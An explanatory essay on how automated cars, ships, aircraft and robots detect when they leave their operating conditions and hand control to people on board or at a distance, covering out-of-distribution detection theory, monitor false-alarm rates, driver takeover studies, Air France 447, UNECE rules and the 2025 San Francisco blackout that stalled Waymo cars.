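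Declining more often reduces errors but leaves more inputs without an answer. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk is its average loss, a measure of error, on that share. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 image classifier that answered only 60% of the time but, when it did, left the right label out of its top five guesses in just 2% of cases. That may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but a moving car can't go without an answer 40% of the time.

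A designer can set a penalty for declining to answer, maximise coverage under a cap on selective risk, or minimise selective risk at a fixed coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to answer when *r*(*x*) is below some threshold. The three differ only in how the designer finds that threshold.

### What a detector can learn from familiar data alone

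Detectors are normally trained only on familiar inputs, which raises the question of whether any method can guarantee that they will recognise unfamiliar ones. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended a result they first published in 2022. They call detection learnable if, given enough familiar examples, some algorithm can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

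Detection of unfamiliar inputs is not learnable if familiar and unfamiliar data can occur in any combination. The difficulty comes from inputs that could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Whether a detector should accept such an input depends on how often it appears in the unfamiliar data, and the training examples contain no information about that.

Fang and colleagues then assumed that familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap. Detection is still not learnable in general if the detector can accept infinitely many inputs and comes from a family of limited complexity, as ordinary neural networks do. Many boundaries fit the same familiar examples, and the unfamiliar data could lie just beyond any of them.

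They also found that, when the groups do not overlap, detection can be learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the family of detectors includes almost every possible rule. It is also learnable when there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, the inputs are bounded, and the family meets a compatibility condition. This condition requires the family to contain, for each familiar distribution, a single detector that is nearly the best both at accepting familiar inputs and at rejecting every kind of unfamiliar input that might accompany them.

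Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached a more hopeful result by assuming that every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then safely accept anything within τ of a training example. As examples accumulate, these neighbourhoods come to cover nearly all familiar inputs. If the familiar region also has a limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need. Assuming only that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap is not enough.

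The impossibility theorems imply that a guarantee requires an assumption about inputs nobody has seen, such as a minimum gap, and road engineers can't check that assumption for every future object. The theorems don't rule out detectors that do well on real roads.

Developers can measure a detector's false alarms on ordinary data, but *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that they can't measure its general detection rate, because they have no representative sample of everything outside the envelope. The detection rate is easier to estimate for a monitor that checks a single attribute, such as location. In the paper's example, half of all out-of-scope uses happen because a car built for Germany has left the country, so a location check that catches 99% of those cases catches 49.5% of the total by itself. *Defining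 Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes learned detectors because each would need its own operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which it is designed to work.

### Rare exits and false alarms

Suppose that a car is outside its envelope in 1 of every 10,000 minutes. Its monitor catches 95% of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. Over a million minutes, the results are:

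| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the envelope | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inside the envelope | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94%. The car gives a false alarm about every 100 minutes, so most drivers would learn to ignore it. Catching every exit would raise the share of real alarms only to 0.99%, because nearly all the alarms come from the large number of ordinary minutes. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm in roughly 10,500 minutes.

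A monitor with so many false alarms can still be worth having if responding to an alarm does little harm. By Chow's reasoning, the car should respond to every alarm if leaving the envelope without a response is more than about 106 times as harmful as a needless response. Slowing down a little might easily meet that test, while stopping on a motorway might not.

Other information can also change the odds that an alarm is correct. If fog is forecast and exits occur in 1 of every 100 minutes, about 49% of the same monitor's alarms are correct.

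### Evidence over time

A monitor can check more than once before it raises an alarm. Suppose it checks every 12 seconds, and each check has the same 95% and 1% rates and is independent of the others. If the monitor requires at least three positive checks out of the five in a minute, it catches 99.9% of the exits, up from 95%, and gives about 10 false alarms in a million minutes. Roughly 91% of its alarms are then real.

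Assuming the checks are independent is optimistic, because consecutive images usually show much the same scene. Suppose that in 0.1% of ordinary minutes something persistent, such as low sun on a wet road, makes every check positive. Repeating the check can't remove these false alarms, which number about 1,000 in a million minutes. The share of alarms that are real therefore falls back to around 9%. A monitor that can't detect a hazard will also miss it on all five checks. Adding a different kind of sensor may help more than repeating the check with the same one.

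Waiting for the third positive check also takes at least 24 seconds from the first, and a car at 30 m/s travels 720 metres in that time. Checking ten times a second would shorten this delay, but the checks would then be even less independent.

If a monitor raises an alarm at the first positive check, each additional check makes a false alarm more likely. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, a run of 100 independent checks has a 63% chance of producing at least one. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), a paper on robot monitors, therefore counts false alarms over a whole run. It also records how long the monitor takes to detect a failure.

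### Results from aircraft and robots

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways. The small network that looked for the runway made an error on 20% of them. Besides the attribute monitor, they tried an image monitor, which measured the brightness, saturation, edges and overall complexity of each image and rejected values that were extreme compared with the training images. An internal monitor rejected images whose features fell outside the range that the network normally produced when it was right. Converted to shares of the network's wrong and right answers, the results were:

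| Monitor | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes (position and attitude) | 77% | 20% |
| Image properties | 80% | 19% |
| Internal features | 80% | 8% |
| All three | 52% | 39% |

The monitors caught largely different errors, which is a good reason to combine them, but combining them also increased false alarms. In moderate artificial fog, the image monitor caught 76% of the errors and rejected 79% of the correct answers, so it was detecting the fog rather than the network's mistakes. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reject this many correct answers are not ready for safety-critical use. They tested deliberately simple monitors on a small network, and more sophisticated monitors might do considerably better.

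Tests on robots have produced both weak and strong results. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applied five standard unfamiliarity detectors to a model that controls a robot arm. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed. Guessing would score 0.5, and the detectors scored 0.54 to 0.70 in one set of tests. On real robots, the Mahalanobis score had a balanced accuracy of 0.63 to 0.78.

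Monitors built to detect failure have done much better. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which checks whether a robot's planned movements stay consistent over time and uses a vision-language model. Sentinel learned only from successful runs, yet it detected over 97% of failures. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), one monitor detected 99% of failures with false alarms in 3% of successful runs, and another detected 95% with false alarms in 6%.

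Failures are common in these experiments, which makes the monitors look more useful than they would be for rare exits. In *RoboMonitor* (2026), a real robot packing reels had 18 failures in 40 trials. The monitor caught 15 of them and triggered no false recoveries, but 40 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 7% per trial. If one run in 10,000 failed, only about 0.3% of alarms would be real, even with the 99% detection rate and 3% false-alarm rate.

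Some high scores also come from a flaw in the tests. A failing robot often keeps trying until time runs out, so failed runs last longer than successful ones. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites an experiment in which a monitor that counted only the robot's batches of movements scored a perfect AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers scored only the early part of each run to correct for this, the AUROC of a monitor that tracked the robot's progress fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

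Even an accurate alarm may come late. The monitor that caught 99% of failures typically raised its alarm 10 control steps after the failure began, and the one that caught 95% took 25 steps. A robot can often still pick up a reel it has dropped, and the reel-packing robot recovered from 13 of the 15 failures its monitor caught. When a car has already driven between the cones, there is less time for the car to recover or for a person to help.

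## Handing control to a person on the spot

An alarm helps only if somebody can act on it in time. The most familiar arrangement is to keep people on board, such as a driver at the wheel or a crew in their cabins, and have the automation alert them when it reaches its limits. For this to work, the automation must be able to keep operating until they are ready to take over.

### The response deadline and the human response time

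The response deadline is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the operation safe without help. The human response time is the longest time a person needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. Rødseth and colleagues argue that a handover is safe only if

response deadline > human response time

The operator must be able to respond in time even when the response is at its slowest and the deadline is at its shortest. If several functions need help, the shortest of their deadlines applies.

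Rødseth and colleagues use the two times to define four degrees of automation and four of human control:

| Degree | Automation | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low: the deadline is zero | None: nobody will respond |
| 1 | Partial: the automation can cope for a while, but can't calculate how long | Available: about 20 minutes, for example a sleeping crew |
| 2 | Constrained: the automation can calculate the deadline | Discontinuous: about 1 minute, for example a crew member busy with another task |
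| 3 | Full: there is no deadline | Continuous: almost no delay |

The difference between partial and constrained automation matters most for a crew that wants to sleep. Partial automation leaves the operator to judge how long it is safe to be away, while constrained automation software can calculate when the operator must be back and call them early enough. One ship can use several combinations during a voyage.

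Estimates of how long a person needs to take over are rough. *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, an earlier paper by Fjørtoft and Rødseth, allowed up to 10 seconds for an operator who is already supervising, 2 minutes for one at the controls but busy with other work, and 10 minutes for one who may be asleep elsewhere. The later paper raised the last figure to 20 minutes.

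Suppose the hypothetical harbour ferry has an operator on board. It is moving at 5 m/s when its software fails to plan a route past a moored barge 600 metres ahead. The ferry will reach the barge in two minutes. An operator who needs one minute to take over would have a minute to spare, but a crew that needs 20 minutes would be 18 minutes too late.

The real deadline is slightly shorter because the ferry also needs room to stop. If it slows at 0.25 m/s², it takes 50 metres to stop, so the operator has to begin within 110 seconds. If the software takes 24 seconds to recognise the problem, 86 seconds remain, which is still enough for the operator who needs a minute. To give the sleeping crew their twenty minutes, the ferry would need more than 6 kilometres of clear water, which is easy to find on the open sea but impossible in a harbour 1,500 metres wide.

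Handing control to a car's driver works best when the software can foresee leaving its operational envelope. If its map shows where the motorway ends, the software can ask for help ten seconds beforehand, or a full minute. Handover works worst for sudden, strange events, which are the ones people usually have in mind when they want a human in reserve. At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, so if a fallen load comes into view 200 metres ahead, the car will reach it in 5.5 seconds, and no rule about warning times can add to that. The car has to brake by itself, which at 5 m/s² takes 130 metres.

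### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the most comprehensive figures, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured takeover time from the takeover request, or from the event itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds. Averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

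Comparisons within the same study show what makes drivers slower or faster:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Watching or reading something without holding it | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
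| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no clear effect, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

Drivers who have more time to take over use some of it to check the mirrors and adjust their seating position, so a slower takeover can be a better one. But they don't use all of it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, includes an experiment in which the average takeover time rose only from 2.07 to 3.08 seconds when the available time was raised from 3 to 15 seconds.

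The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds does not show that a ten-second warning is long enough, because the reported averages exclude drivers who never responded. Many participants also took over several times in one session, which made them quicker, and only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe warning time, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers.

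Drivers also need time after they take over. Liang and colleagues divide the warning time into the takeover time and a buffer for dealing with the hazard. In the studies they compared, researchers recommended warnings of 5 to 15 seconds, and the buffer averaged 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time. In one experiment, the minimum buffer was 4 seconds.

Some drivers could run short of time even when the average takeover takes less than half the warning time. In one study, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Response times usually have a long upper tail, so this calculation assumes a log-normal distribution. With a ten-second warning, about 1.2% of the drivers would not take over in time. If they also need a 4-second buffer after taking over, they have to take over within 6 seconds, and about 16% would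 fail to. The true figure is probably lower, because these drivers were not in an urgent situation and some would have hurried if they had been.

A much longer warning isn't always better. Liang and colleagues cite research in which drivers could mistake a very early request for a false alarm because nothing seemed wrong yet. They propose an adaptive warning, in which the car predicts how long the driver will need in the current traffic and adds a buffer. That could work for the end of a motorway. But the car can't request a takeover for a fallen load before it detects the load, so it can only give a slow driver more time by driving more slowly beforehand.

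### Why a quick hand is not yet good control

In many experiments, a takeover counts as complete when the driver has turned the steering wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal by 10%. A driver who swerves the wrong way can therefore record a fast takeover time. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers under time pressure or mental strain responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

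*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reviews research in which drivers who were more aware of their surroundings put their hands back on the wheel sooner, but did not consistently take over sooner or drive better afterwards. Mental load and stress predicted the quality of the takeover better than awareness did. A driver who knows where every other car is may still lack the spare attention to choose between braking and changing lanes.

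The best recent evidence from real roads concerns Level 2 systems, whose drivers are supposed to watch the road at all times. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers. They excluded takeovers made only to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, and studied 6,206 of the rest. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off.

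Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch to manual control than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the automation disengaged.

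This shows that the transfer of control often happens in the middle of the emergency, so it makes sense to keep automatic emergency braking on throughout. Taking over didn't necessarily cause the danger, since the drivers probably intervened because the gap was closing, and any driver's braking takes a moment to have an effect.

In the same recordings, the driver began to act before the automation switched off in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering. Drivers were also more likely to take over when the car approached the vehicle ahead more aggressively than a model of human braking predicted, which suggests that they were watching and had noticed. But the collection contains only takeovers, so it can't show how often a driver should have taken over and didn't.

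### The ironies of automation

The classic argument against relying on a human in reserve comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and aircraft whose operators had become supervisors. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate. Those parts usually include taking over in an emergency.

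Bainbridge's first concern was attention. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double step. Within half an hour, they began to miss more of the double steps. Monitoring good automation is a similar task, with much longer gaps between the events that matter. People do this kind of work badly, and Uber had assigned it to its operator in Tempe.

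People also lose skills that they don't practise. An operator who once controlled a plant by hand gets rusty after years of watching it run, and the next generation of operators may never have had the skill. The loss affects thinking at least as much as handling. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound, while they had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display.

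Even a skilled operator needs a current picture of what the machine is doing, and a driver who has been reading has ten seconds to form one when asked to take over. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. This is a problem for the deadline inequality because it means a person's response time isn't fixed. It probably grows as the automation improves and requests to intervene become rarer. A manufacturer might underestimate it by testing volunteers who take over four times in an afternoon, when the people who buy the car will take over once a year.

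People who cite Bainbridge's ironies sometimes overlook that automation can reduce the number of botched handovers even if it makes each handover riskier. Suppose that better software reduces the number of handovers on a given stretch of driving from 100 to 1, while lack of practice raises the chance of botching each one from 0.1% to 1%. The expected number of botched handovers still falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The ironies are therefore a reason to doubt the human as a safeguard, but they don't by themselves show that people would be safer without the automation.

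When a system rarely leaves its operational envelope, most of its requests for the driver to take over are likely to be false alarms. Frequent requests would give drivers practice, but drivers who had learned to expect false alarms might be slow to respond. Raising the alarm threshold to remove most false alarms will give drivers more reason to believe a request, but the monitor will miss more exits from the envelope, and drivers will be out of practice when a real request comes.

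### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. France's air accident investigator, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its 2012 final report.

Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that an aircraft uses to measure its airspeed. The measurements stopped agreeing, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight control system also switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. About a second after the autopilot disconnected, one of the co-pilots said that he had the controls.

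By the standard of most driving studies, this takeover was excellent. The airspeed readings came back within about a minute, and the crew could have kept the aircraft in steady flight until then by holding a suitable nose angle and thrust. Instead, the co-pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

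A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling at thousands of feet per minute. The crew never identified the stall, and the co-pilot kept pulling the nose up for most of the descent. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

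The stall warning made things worse. Its designers had set it to ignore the angle sensors at very low measured speeds, when their readings are unreliable. The stall became so deep that the measured speed fell into that range and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, the right response, the speed rose and the warning started again. A crew that already distrusted its instruments could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

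The accident fits Bainbridge's argument closely. The automation had done nearly all the flying at high altitude, where an aircraft is more sensitive to the controls and has a narrower range of safe speeds. It disconnected when its measurements became unreliable, so the pilots had to take over when flying was hardest, with some of the same bad data. The BEA found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed there.

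The pilots reached the controls almost at once, but response time in the inequality also includes the time it takes to understand the situation, and they never understood it. This crew failed at the handover, but it was possible, since crews of other Airbus aircraft had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and carried on safely.

Some of the difficulty was also specific to flying. The pilots had no visible horizon and had to work out from conflicting instruments whether they were falling, while a driver can usually see the road. But unlike most drivers, they were professionals with regular simulator training and had over four minutes to respond.

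### What the rules ask of the driver

International vehicle rules bind manufacturers, so they describe the driver's role through what the car has to check. National traffic law sets the driver's own duties. Germany's Road Traffic Act, for example, lets the driver of a Level 3 car look away from the traffic, but the driver must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system issues a takeover request or when it is obvious that the conditions for its intended use no longer hold. The second duty makes the driver a backup in case the car fails to detect that it has left its operational envelope, although a driver who is allowed to look away may find this hard to notice.

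The most detailed requirements are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorways. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the current one allows 130. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available to take over before switching the system on and for as long as it is active. The car must confirm availability by at least two signs in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls.

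When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues what the regulation calls a "transition demand". Any film or game on the car's own screen stops. The demand includes a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and it must become more insistent within four seconds. The car keeps driving in the meantime, and normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop.

If the car is approaching a known limit of its operational envelope, such as the end of a motorway, the system must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, travelling for those ten seconds and then braking at 4 m/s² takes 524 metres, so the request must come at least that far ahead. For roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry, the system only has to make the request as soon as it detects the problem. After a severe failure,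 the car may start stopping at once, without waiting ten seconds.

Taking the wheel after a takeover request isn't enough to switch the system off. The car also has to confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking mainly at the road or the mirrors. This is a sensible response to the evidence on hasty takeovers, but checking a driver's gaze can't confirm what the driver has understood.

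The UN driving rules of 2026 cover a much wider range of vehicles. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary from a vehicle security company, explains that the rules distinguish features that need a "fallback user" from those that don't. If a feature needs one, the system must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control, to prevent mode confusion, in which the person and the car each leave the driving to the other. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of late corrections to the draft UN Regulation, shows that the draft includes a criterion for gaze toward the area relevant to driving. According to UNECE, the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case than on strict pass-or-fail tests, so a manufacturer may have to argue that its drivers get enough time, not just meet a fixed number.

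China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, if the fallback user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must move to the roadside and stop there if it safely can, and must let the user intervene while it does so.

All of these rules require the car to stop itself if the driver doesn't respond, since some drivers won't. If the car can always stop safely by itself, the main purpose of the handover is to let the journey continue. The driver is essential to safety only where stopping would be dangerous or the car can't stop by itself.

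### Whether driver monitoring and training are enough

Driver monitoring answers part of Bainbridge's objection. A camera can detect that a driver has fallen asleep, turned round or climbed into the back, which are the cases where human response time is longest. But Regulation 157 permits long delays. If a driver dozed off just after passing the availability checks, up to 30 seconds might pass before the car detected it, followed by 15 seconds of warnings and then the ten-second request. A car at 130 km/h travels about 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. The automation is still driving, so the delay is harmless unless the car leaves its envelope in that time.

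A larger problem is that drivers can look at the road without thinking about driving. In the introduction to *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 driver assistance, UNECE concedes that current monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but is "not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". It also accepts that drivers are likely to supervise a system less as it gets better. Bainbridge made the same points about attention, and they matter here because Level 2 systems depend on the driver's supervision for safety.

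The evidence for training is stronger than one might expect. Drivers were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers instead of designing more elaborate alerts. But the second takeover usually came in the same session or soon after, often in the same scenario, so the result is weak evidence of how a driver who practised two years ago would handle a different situation.

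Airlines can make pilots practise, but car makers have no comparable power over their customers. Since the Air France 447 crash, regulators in the United States and elsewhere have required airline pilots to rehearse recovery from a full stall in simulators. UNECE requires manufacturers of driver-assistance systems to supply educational material, but acknowledges that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand it. In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, warns regulators not to underestimate the demands on people who have to supervise these systems, and says that its clubs will help to educate drivers.

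An instructor can stage the end of a motorway or a failed sensor, but not a hazard that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge advised teaching general strategies for unfamiliar faults. For a driver, the most useful strategy may be to slow down before working out the problem, since slowing down takes less skill than steering through it.

Monitoring and training therefore make a handover on the road more reliable, but not dependable at ten seconds' notice. On a slow ship whose crew is awake, the same measures may well be enough, because the crew has minutes to understand what has gone wrong. Lack of practice is harder to fix when each car has its own driver. Someone who answered requests from a whole fleet would handle them every day, but would have to do so remotely.

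## Help from people at a distance

People who help driverless cars from a distance see the road only through a data connection, and many cars may need them at once.

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or permission, and the car keeps driving itself. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), written for a company that runs driverless lorries, compares this to the help that dispatchers give human drivers. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes from afar, so every correction has to travel over the connection. If the picture takes 250 milliseconds to reach the remote driver and the command takes another 250 to return, the car covers 6.7 metres at 30 mph, or 2.2 metres at 10 mph, before counting the driver's reaction time.

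### One request

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a driverless taxi that reaches roadworks with an unusual arrangement of cones. The car can slow down or stop while its software sends remote staff a question about which lane the cones close. The software keeps control of the car while it waits, and often finds the answer by itself.

When the car needs help, a remote agent looks at live video from its outside cameras and a three-dimensional model of what its sensors have detected. The agent can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The agent may only need to mark a lane as closed. In harder cases, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or draw a path for it to consider.

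The software then checks the answer against the car's current surroundings and decides whether to follow it. If the software rejects the advice and the car stays where it is, Waymo may have to send a roadside crew to drive it away. The agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from another city.

Cars run by Motional, another robotaxi company, send a proposed plan along with the question. Motional's letter to the US Senate gives the example of a car that stops at a blocked pick-up area. The agent can approve the car's plan or suggest two lane changes to get past.

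Remote staff also help after something has gone wrong, as in two cases that each involved a single Waymo car. When one hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to NTSB. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that a police officer who needed to move a car during a shooting in Austin, Texas, took nearly a minute, with help from the company's staff, to switch off the automation and drive the car into a garage.

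### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares the answers, including some that the companies supplied later:

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Where staff work | One-way delay in the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
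| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | No, apart from an unused 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
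| Zoox | No | United States | At worst 333 ms |

Tesla's staff can take direct control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped. Tesla says in its letter that this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that one of Tesla's crash filings describes a collision involving a remote operator. Aurora rules out remote driving, partly so that an intruder who broke into the connection could not steer a lorry. Waymo's tool lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move slowly from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder. As of February, staff had used it only in training.

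Senator Markey's office treats the delays as a serious danger and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. It acknowledges that no research has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. For assistance, the agent's response time probably matters more than the connection delay. According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s moves half a metre in the extra 100 milliseconds that a message takes to or from Waymo's overseas centres, but 50 metres in the ten seconds an agent might take to think and reply. A faster connection would do little to keep that answer up to date, so the car has to check it against the current scene.

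Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad. They make up about half of its agents and need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one, although Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive. Markey's office considers this arrangement an unprecedented risk. Only agents in the United States do the more demanding work, such as dealing with the police after a collision.

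All seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that it would reveal little, because its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an agent answers. May Mobility warned that companies count interventions differently, so comparisons could mislead. Motional did say that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but this doesn't show whether its cars need less help overall.

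Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. These figures date from February, when Waymo served six cities. By August it was putting cars in 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

The staffing figures don't measure how much the cars depend on people. Waymo's fleet was driving over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent spent on duty. If each answer takes 30 seconds, agents could have been answering a question for every three miles of driving, or they could have been idle for most of the day.

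The companies are right that a raw count of requests would exaggerate this dependence. They could instead publish how many requests the car failed to resolve by itself, how long it waited, and whether it was blocking a lane. This would reveal little about how the software works.

The companies' main reply to Markey is that their vehicles don't need remote help to be safe. Aurora, for instance, requires that an unanswered request not affect a lorry's safety, because the lorry can pull off the freeway by itself. In a letter asking the US road safety regulator to investigate, Markey (2026) accepts that remote assistance is "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup, but his office objects that the companies assume a vehicle can always reach a safe place without advice. About six weeks before he wrote to the companies, many of Waymo's cars had failed to reach one.

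### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. It could handle these junctions but sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was right to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

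Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many confirmation requests in a short time that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for answers. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. This figure may count some cars more than once, since it is half the fleet that Waymo reported for all six of its cities in February.

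In at least 63 cases, somebody had to go and retrieve a car by hand, and the city's emergency workers dealt with at least two of these. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times and in one case waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo eventually suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

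In January, a Waymo representative told California's regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). The known cases are few, but there may be others. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, cautioned that the city's records can't fully show how the cars affected emergency response.

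Waymo apologised at a city hearing on 2 March 2026. By then it had begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It had also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

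Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). The two are hard to separate here because the rule that made cars request confirmation was part of the software, and Waymo had kept it while the fleet grew too large for the staff who answered the requests.

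The blackout also casts doubt on how Waymo classifies its cars. A Level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car might be better described as Level 3 if it waits for advice by pausing in a live traffic lane, in a way no human driver would. On that view, the remote agent does the job of the driver who takes over in a Level 3 car, even though the agent never touches the controls.

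### Why the requests came together

A small staff can serve a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs an answer once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. An average of 25 agents are busy at any moment. If the requests are independent, that number has a standard deviation of only 5, so 70 agents are more than enough.

In a blackout, the requests are no longer independent. Cars with the same software meet the same problem all over the city within minutes. If 1,500 of them send a request at the same moment, 70 agents who each take 30 seconds per request need nearly 11 minutes to clear the queue:

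1,500 × 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 643 seconds

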